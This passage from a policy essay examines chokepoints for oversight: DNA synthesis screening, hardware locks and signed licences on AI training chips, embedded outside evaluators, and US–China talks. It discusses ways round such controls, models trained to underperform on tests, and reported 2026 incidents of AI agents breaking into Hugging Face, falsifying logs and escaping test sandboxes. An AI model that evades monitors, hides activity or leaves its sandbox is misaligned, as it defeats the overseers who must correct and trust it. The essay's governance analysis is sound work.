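| Several parties judge independently | Partly, since they share the applicant's documents | Rarely, since one company can accept an order |
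| Approvers have real power to refuse | The funding agency does, but the national body only makes recommendations | Yes, though a refusal costs the supplier money |
| Approvers learn only what they need | Partly | Yes for software like SecureDNA, less so for human reviewers |
| Someone looks for failures | The national body may audit but need not | NIST will test, if it has the money |
| The rule binds people outside the scheme | No | No |

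Congress could address much of the last row by covering every supplier and laboratory in the United States, whoever pays for the work. Foreign suppliers would be harder to reach, although Congress could make screening a condition of selling to American customers.

The lack of a second approver for DNA orders would be easier to fix. For the few orders that match the most dangerous sequences, the supplier could ask the biosafety officer at the customer's institution to confirm the purpose. Unlike the supplier, the officer would not lose a sale by refusing, and would know more about the laboratory. But the officer might want the project to succeed, so the supplier should keep its right to refuse. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a co-founder of SecureDNA, already expects the new policy to give biosafety officers much more work. If they had to review every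 match, they would probably start approving orders without reading them. When a customer has no institution, the supplier would need another independent reviewer or would have to refuse the order.

Synthetic DNA may also become less useful as a chokepoint. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help against any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Monrad and colleagues report that technical advances over the previous six months have already forced them to change their plans. They are starting to look at other suppliers, including contract laboratories and sellers of live pathogens, and say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

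## Worked case: chips used to train AI

Training the largest AI models also depends on a few suppliers. To train a model, a company runs an enormous number of calculations that gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the software, data or finished weights can copy them and send them anywhere, but the chips that do the calculations can't be copied. Several proposals would therefore build a requirement for other parties' consent into the chips.

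### Why chips are a chokepoint

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists four features that make AI chips easier to control than the other things developers need. Large training runs are hard to hide because they use thousands of specialized chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Suppliers can withhold chips from a developer, which isn't possible with a published algorithm. Regulators can measure how much computing a developer has used. Only a few companies can carry out certain steps in making the chips, such as printing their finest circuits.

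By the paper's estimate, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule that covered only these chips would not affect phones or laptops.

President Biden used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in a 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to the paper, renting the computing for a training run of that size would cost at least US$100 million, but its assumptions about speed and price imply about US$520 million. They also imply 94 million hours on one H100, a leading Nvidia chip of the time, so a developer would need about 43,000 H100s to finish in three months.

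### Signing a training run

In 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed a "start switch" that would let chips begin a large training run only after every party had signed to approve it. The parties might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Under the proposal, they should have a reason to judge the risk accurately, which would rule out a company that hoped to delay a competitor.

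Signatories would need to know the run's "relevant features", which the paper does not list. These would presumably include the amount of computing, the data, the tests the developer plans, and the measures that will protect the weights from theft. Companies guard some of these details closely. Even the amount of computing could help a rival estimate the cost of catching up. A zero-knowledge proof might show that a run stayed below a computing limit without revealing the amount used.

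However, the signatories have to decide before the most useful information exists, because nobody can test a model until the developer has trained it. A designer could therefore require new signatures at several points during the run, after tests on the partly trained model. At the paper's rental price of US$5.60 per chip per hour, leaving 43,000 chips idle for a day would cost about US$5.8 million, or 1 per cent of the cost of the run. That seems affordable if the tests work, but a developer might train a model to do badly on them.

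### A lock inside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report written for the British government research funder ARIA, describes hardware that could enforce a rule of this kind. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, which could read all the data and instructions going in and out. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign reports. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would be public so that any government could examine it.

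The companion report *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says the guarantee processor would need a reliable clock because some of its rules would depend on the time. It would also need a secure source of random numbers for its cryptography.

Governments could use this hardware just to check one another's claims. The processors in a data centre would combine their records into a signed statement, for example that a model had used less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. Alternatively, the processors could block any work that broke a rule or lacked a licence. Governments might license large runs in general, or they might have to sign each run separately before it could start.

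The licences would have to expire unless renewed, because a chip's owner controls every message that reaches it. The owner could block an order to stop, but could not forge a renewal.

Governments would also have to decide how many of them must sign a licence. If any one signature were enough, no single hostile government could disable a company's chips, but the most permissive government would decide which runs went ahead. That would bring back the unilateralist's curse. Requiring every government to sign would remove that danger but let any one of them stop a run.

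### Who can change the rules

AI develops quickly, so any fixed set of rules would soon be out of date. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a simple way to update them:

1. Every approver, probably a major state or group of states, must sign a new set of rules before the chips will accept it.
2. Each set lasts for a limited time, such as three months. A chip then stops working unless its owner has installed the next set.
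3. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

Without the third step, any approver could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. An approver that had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips would have a strong reason to do this, because only its rivals would lose the use of their chips.

A state could also use the power to extend the old rules to cheat. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly sign stricter rules and then privately extend the old ones for chips in a hidden data centre. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but if there are only three approvers, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. As a partial remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a secure device that cannot sign two conflicting sets of rules.

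Giving every approver a veto over new rules makes it difficult for one state to use the system for its own political ends. But if chips may do anything the rules do not forbid, this veto also lets the most risk-tolerant party block a new restriction, whereas a veto over each training run lets the most cautious party stop the run. A designer who wants caution therefore needs to decide first what the chips may do when the approvers disagree.

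The alternative is a *k*-of-*n* rule that does not require unanimity. A majority could then single out one state, perhaps by slowing down a type of chip that only that state uses. If six of nine votes could pass such a measure, a state would need four to block it. The most powerful states would probably refuse to join without four votes each, and those votes would give them vetoes in practice.

### A minimum that nobody can take away

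When its rules expire, a chip could fall back on a short list of permitted uses, called a baseline ruleset, instead of shutting down. Petrie and colleagues compare this list to a bill of rights. The ruleset might allow any calculation on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside world. It might also allow specific tasks that the authorities had already signed as safe, such as answering questions with a particular model.

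This would make a deadlock much less harmful. Hospitals and businesses could keep using approved models while governments argued about new ones, and a state that lost a vote would give up less. A government would also find it harder to censor small models. But a state that wanted to lead in AI would probably still object to a baseline that indefinitely kept it from developing advanced models.

The permanence that protects users also makes mistakes hard to correct. Owners would have little reason to install an update that narrowed the baseline, so a loophole could last as long as the chips. The authorities might also approve a model and discover years later that people could use it to do serious harm. Early versions of the hardware might not support a baseline.

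### A signature every week

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposed a simpler and blunter control. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if they received weekly signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe. He would use this control only if making people legally liable for the harm their AI caused looked too weak.

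The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not exempt an army or a favoured company. They would not need to know anything about individual runs, which makes this the most private of the designs. But they could not stop one dangerous run without stopping everything else on the same kind of chip. A refusal would be extremely disruptive, so they might hesitate until the danger was obvious. Even then, the refusal could take up to a week to have any effect.

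Accidental shutdowns are another risk. If each body had a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing any given week's signature, independently of the others, the chance of at least one worldwide shutdown in a year would be about 14 per cent. A grace period of a few days would reduce that chance, but it would also delay the effect of a deliberate refusal to sign.

### Would rivals keep the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival powers would keep to an agreement on AI. They give a value of 1 to keeping it. If *U* is the value of winning an AI race, *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *w* is the chance that the first side to break the agreement would otherwise win, then neither side gains by breaking it as long as

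*U × (1 − d) × w < 1*

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds unless breaking it first would give a side more than about a 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection should keep that chance closer to 50 per cent, because the other side could soon start racing too. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent.

The model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.4, the limit in the first example would fall from 74 to about 65 per cent, because a government that expected to survive defeat would be more willing to take the risk.

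Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relies only on checking claims would probably be more stable than one enforced by locks on the chips. A state that secretly defeats the locks can race while its rivals' chips are still locked. With checking alone, a state that discovers cheating can start racing at once with its own unrestricted chips. But having unrestricted chips would also let any side begin a dangerous race overnight.

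### Trusting the hardware

States would also have to trust the factory. A government might fear that a rival had hidden a flaw in the guarantee processor, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two rival blocs could build its own. The chip would lock if the two processors' outputs did not match. Inspectors could also take apart one device in every 1,000.

If a factory had produced 1,000 compromised devices, this inspection would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had produced only one, the chance of finding it would be 0.1 per cent. A state would probably need many such devices to train a powerful model secretly, but one might be enough to steal the weights of somebody else's model. The owners of valuable models would therefore still need their own security.

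*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that any mechanism for disabling chips remotely could be a target for hackers or even for an AI system that had escaped control. Monitoring could also expose trade secrets and personal information, and governments could use control over computing to suppress dissent. The paper recommends limiting controls to industrial-scale computing. In Aarne and Petrie's design, a chip's owner would always know what information an authority was asking for and could refuse to provide it. The ability to refuse might not protect owners much in countries without independent courts.

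Petrie and colleagues expected this hardware to take several years to develop and hoped that American export rules would create early demand for it. The Biden administration had issued rules in January 2025 that required strict security for some data centres abroad, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind them.

### Getting around the locks

A state could avoid the locks by building chips without them, smuggling chips, or connecting large numbers of weaker ones. Millions of chips already in use have no guarantee processor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that cutting a country off from advanced chips gives it a stronger reason to develop its own supply chain, and the original suppliers would then have no influence over that country. Inspectors would therefore have to watch chip factories as well as data centres.

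More efficient training would weaken the scheme more gradually. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that needs ten times the licensing threshold today would fall below it in a little over three years. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to license many more companies and universities. The most advanced models would probably still need a great deal of computing, so the scheme could give the world time to prepare for each new ability before it became widely available.

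Developers could also divide a large system into smaller models, each below the threshold. Some systems already send each question to one of several specialized networks, and a guarantee processor with access to only one network might not detect that it was part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect splitting a system this way to make it less capable. They suggest that regulators look for developers doing many similar runs at once.

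Some dangerous models may not need large training runs. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ calculations to train, less than a thousandth of the 2023 threshold. A model that needs a large run can also become dangerous after training. Researchers removed the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published, with a single chip and US$200.

A guarantee processor also cannot detect how someone intends to use a result. When a model searches a hospital's software for flaws, the calculations may look the same whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them.

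### Outside evaluators enter the laboratories

Developers have started by letting more people see their work. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also left supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organizations' systems. A start switch would not have been enough to prevent these incidents, because the companies had already trained the models. The incidents gave outsiders good reason to doubt that a developer should monitor its systems alone.

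In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. They found it harder to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people saying that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

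Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October. Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, though it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need its approval to publish.

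OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. These four evaluators can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate questions such as whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether anyone would notice if a model did so.

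In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

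### Are the evaluators independent?

In September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR has no such partnership, but it now works inside both companies, so a danger that its methods miss could go unnoticed at both.

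Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was the way they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may now be less candid. A company could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which questions employees may answer without asking a manager.

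### The accord and the audit law

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board will receive reports and make sure problems are fixed.

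The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that it may make sense to turn the promises into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump had also ordered a voluntary system in June for the government to examine advanced models before release. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks in about February 2027.

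Illinois's audit law makes outside review more secure, because a company can abandon a promise more easily than a legal duty. An audit is still a weaker check than requiring sign-off on a training run, because an auditor who finds a serious fault can stop the work only if the law provides for it.

### The United States and China

A lock on chips would ultimately need the consent of both the United States and China, which have only begun to discuss AI. In 2024, American officials went to Switzerland to discuss the risk of losing control of it. The Chinese delegation treated the concern as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tended to see any American proposal for limits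 as "a trap". A lock designed in the United States would probably meet the same suspicion. The two governments did agree later in 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In their official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promised only to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

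The incident channel will need further rules before it can work reliably. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

| Arrangement | Who can see | Who can refuse | Does a refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
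| Start switch (proposed) | Signatories see the main features of each run | Any signatory | Yes, on chips with the lock |
| Guarantee processors with agreed rules (proposed) | Other states see the claims they have agreed to check | Any approver can block a new rule | Yes, but the old rules may continue |
| Weekly signatures (proposed) | The three bodies need to see nothing about a run | Any of the three | Yes, for every equipped chip |
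| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers, with some exclusions | Only Anthropic | METR has no refusal to enforce |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Four organizations, as each assessment requires | Only OpenAI | The evaluators have no refusal to enforce |
| White House accord | An auditor and a board committee at each company | Only the company | No outsider has a refusal to enforce |
| US–China dialogue | Each government sees what the other shares | Neither can block the other's runs | No |

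Anthropic or OpenAI could give its evaluators a veto without new hardware. It could sign a contract not to begin a training run above a certain size until, say, two of three evaluators had consented in writing. The evaluators already have much of the information they would need. They would also need funding that the company could not withdraw after a refusal, and someone other than the company would have to be able to enforce the contract in court. The veto would bind only the company that signed, so a developer that feared falling behind would have good reason to wait for its rivals to sign as well.
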